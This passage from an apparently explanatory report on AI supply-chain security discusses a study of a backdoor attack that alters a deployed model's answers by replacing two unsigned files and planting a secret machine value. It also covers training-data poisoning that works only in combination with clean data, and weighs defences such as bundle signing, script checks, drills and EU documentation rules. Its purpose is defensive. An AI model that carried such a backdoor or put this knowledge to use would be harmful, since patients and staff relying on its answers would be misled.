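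On the five models in the main test, the altered text appeared in 91% to 100% of cases without defences and 68% to 82% with them. This drop is weak evidence that the defences worked, because one of the four, partial signing, could not have blocked the attack. It covers the model's weights but not the two files that the attack uses. The measured success rate still fell by 12 to 23 percentage points with partial signing, and the other three defences lowered it by only 2 to 7 points more. Arif and colleagues attribute success rates below 100% partly to the way programs format and read the answers, which may explain much of the drop.

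Signing all the files as one bundle would stop a stranger from replacing two of them. Arif and colleagues base this claim on how signatures work, not on an experiment. Their reasoning assumes that the signer was honest. They also propose a check that compares the script in use with an approved copy and logs which version produced each answer. The check added less than 0.5% to response times, but it would accept a malicious script if the approved copy was malicious too.

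The attack also needs a secret value in the setup of the machine that runs the model, so an attacker who only publishes files still has to get that value onto the victim's machine. Someone involved in the installation could do this much more easily than an outsider.

The hospital only has to test the combination of files it will run, provided it repeats the test whenever any file changes. It can't test every combination, since ten files can form 1,013 combinations of two or more (2¹⁰ − 10 − 1). It should run the test on the machine that staff will use, because a condition that depends on the machine may be absent elsewhere. The hospital can also store the model's raw answer beside the version that staff see. It should investigate any difference that ordinary formatting can't explain, whichever file caused it.

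Training data needs the same treatment, since some poisoned examples work only in combination with clean ones. A team that tests each delivery separately should also test a model trained on the final mixture.

### Does this only produce paperwork?

A team could fill in every document the guidance recommends and be no safer. The Coalition for Secure AI's list for a finished application includes filters, lookup databases, caches, tools and login systems, each with its version and settings. A hospital with two engineers could spend much of the year keeping this list up to date.

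A drill would show which records are worth keeping and which are missing. Once or twice a year, a manager picks one source and tells the engineers to assume it was poisoned on a particular date. The engineers have a day to name every affected model, restore an earlier version of each and identify the supplier's contact. If nobody uses a document in several drills, the hospital can probably stop producing it, unless the law requires it.

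Automation removes much of the remaining work. A program can calculate a hash and block training if the hash doesn't match, which takes no staff time after setup. Chuvakin advises capturing records while a dataset or model is being made, so that nobody has to reconstruct them later.

### Does it favour large firms?

Large firms can spread the fixed costs of audits and documentation over more sales. The EU has tried to reduce this advantage. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment simplifies documentation duties for small and medium-sized firms and for somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. This helps small vendors stay in business, but the hospital may then learn less about what it is buying, even though a poisoned answer from a small vendor is just as harmful.

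The Australian guidance's advice to use trusted and reputable suppliers may favour large firms more than any paperwork requirement does. A new company with complete lineage records could lose a contract to a well-known one that has none. Buyers can avoid this by asking every supplier for the same evidence and using reputation only to break ties.

Small teams would also gain from sharing work. If 1,000 teams each spent 100 hours reading a sample of the same public dataset, they would spend 100,000 hours in total. One shared review of all 60,000 questions would take 2,000 hours, but all 1,000 teams would then miss whatever those reviewers missed. Two separate reviews would still take only 4% of the original total, and would be less likely to miss the same problems.

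### Does it burden open-source developers?

Volunteers who publish a dataset or a model for free have no income from it to pay for audits. If the required controls become too burdensome, some will stop publishing. That could make the supply chain less safe, because outsiders can scan a model's weights only if its developer releases them, and much of the research on backdoors depends on open models.

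The AI Act partly allows for this. Suppliers to a high-risk system must normally agree in writing to give its developer the necessary information and help. The Act exempts those who publish components under a free and open-source licence, except for general-purpose AI models. This protects volunteers but leaves the hospital to check their material.

That is mostly a fair division, because the hospital knows how it will use the data and benefits from it. Some tasks are much easier for the publisher, though. Only the maintainers of the symptom questions reliably know when they copied the forum archive, and they can write down the date in a minute. Model-sharing sites could automatically calculate hashes, which takes seconds, and prompt uploaders for their sources, so volunteers would need no security expertise.

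Signing doesn't have to reveal a volunteer's identity either. A volunteer can publish under a pseudonym and sign every release with the same key, which lets users confirm that each new version comes from the same person. Users still have to decide whether to trust that person's first release.
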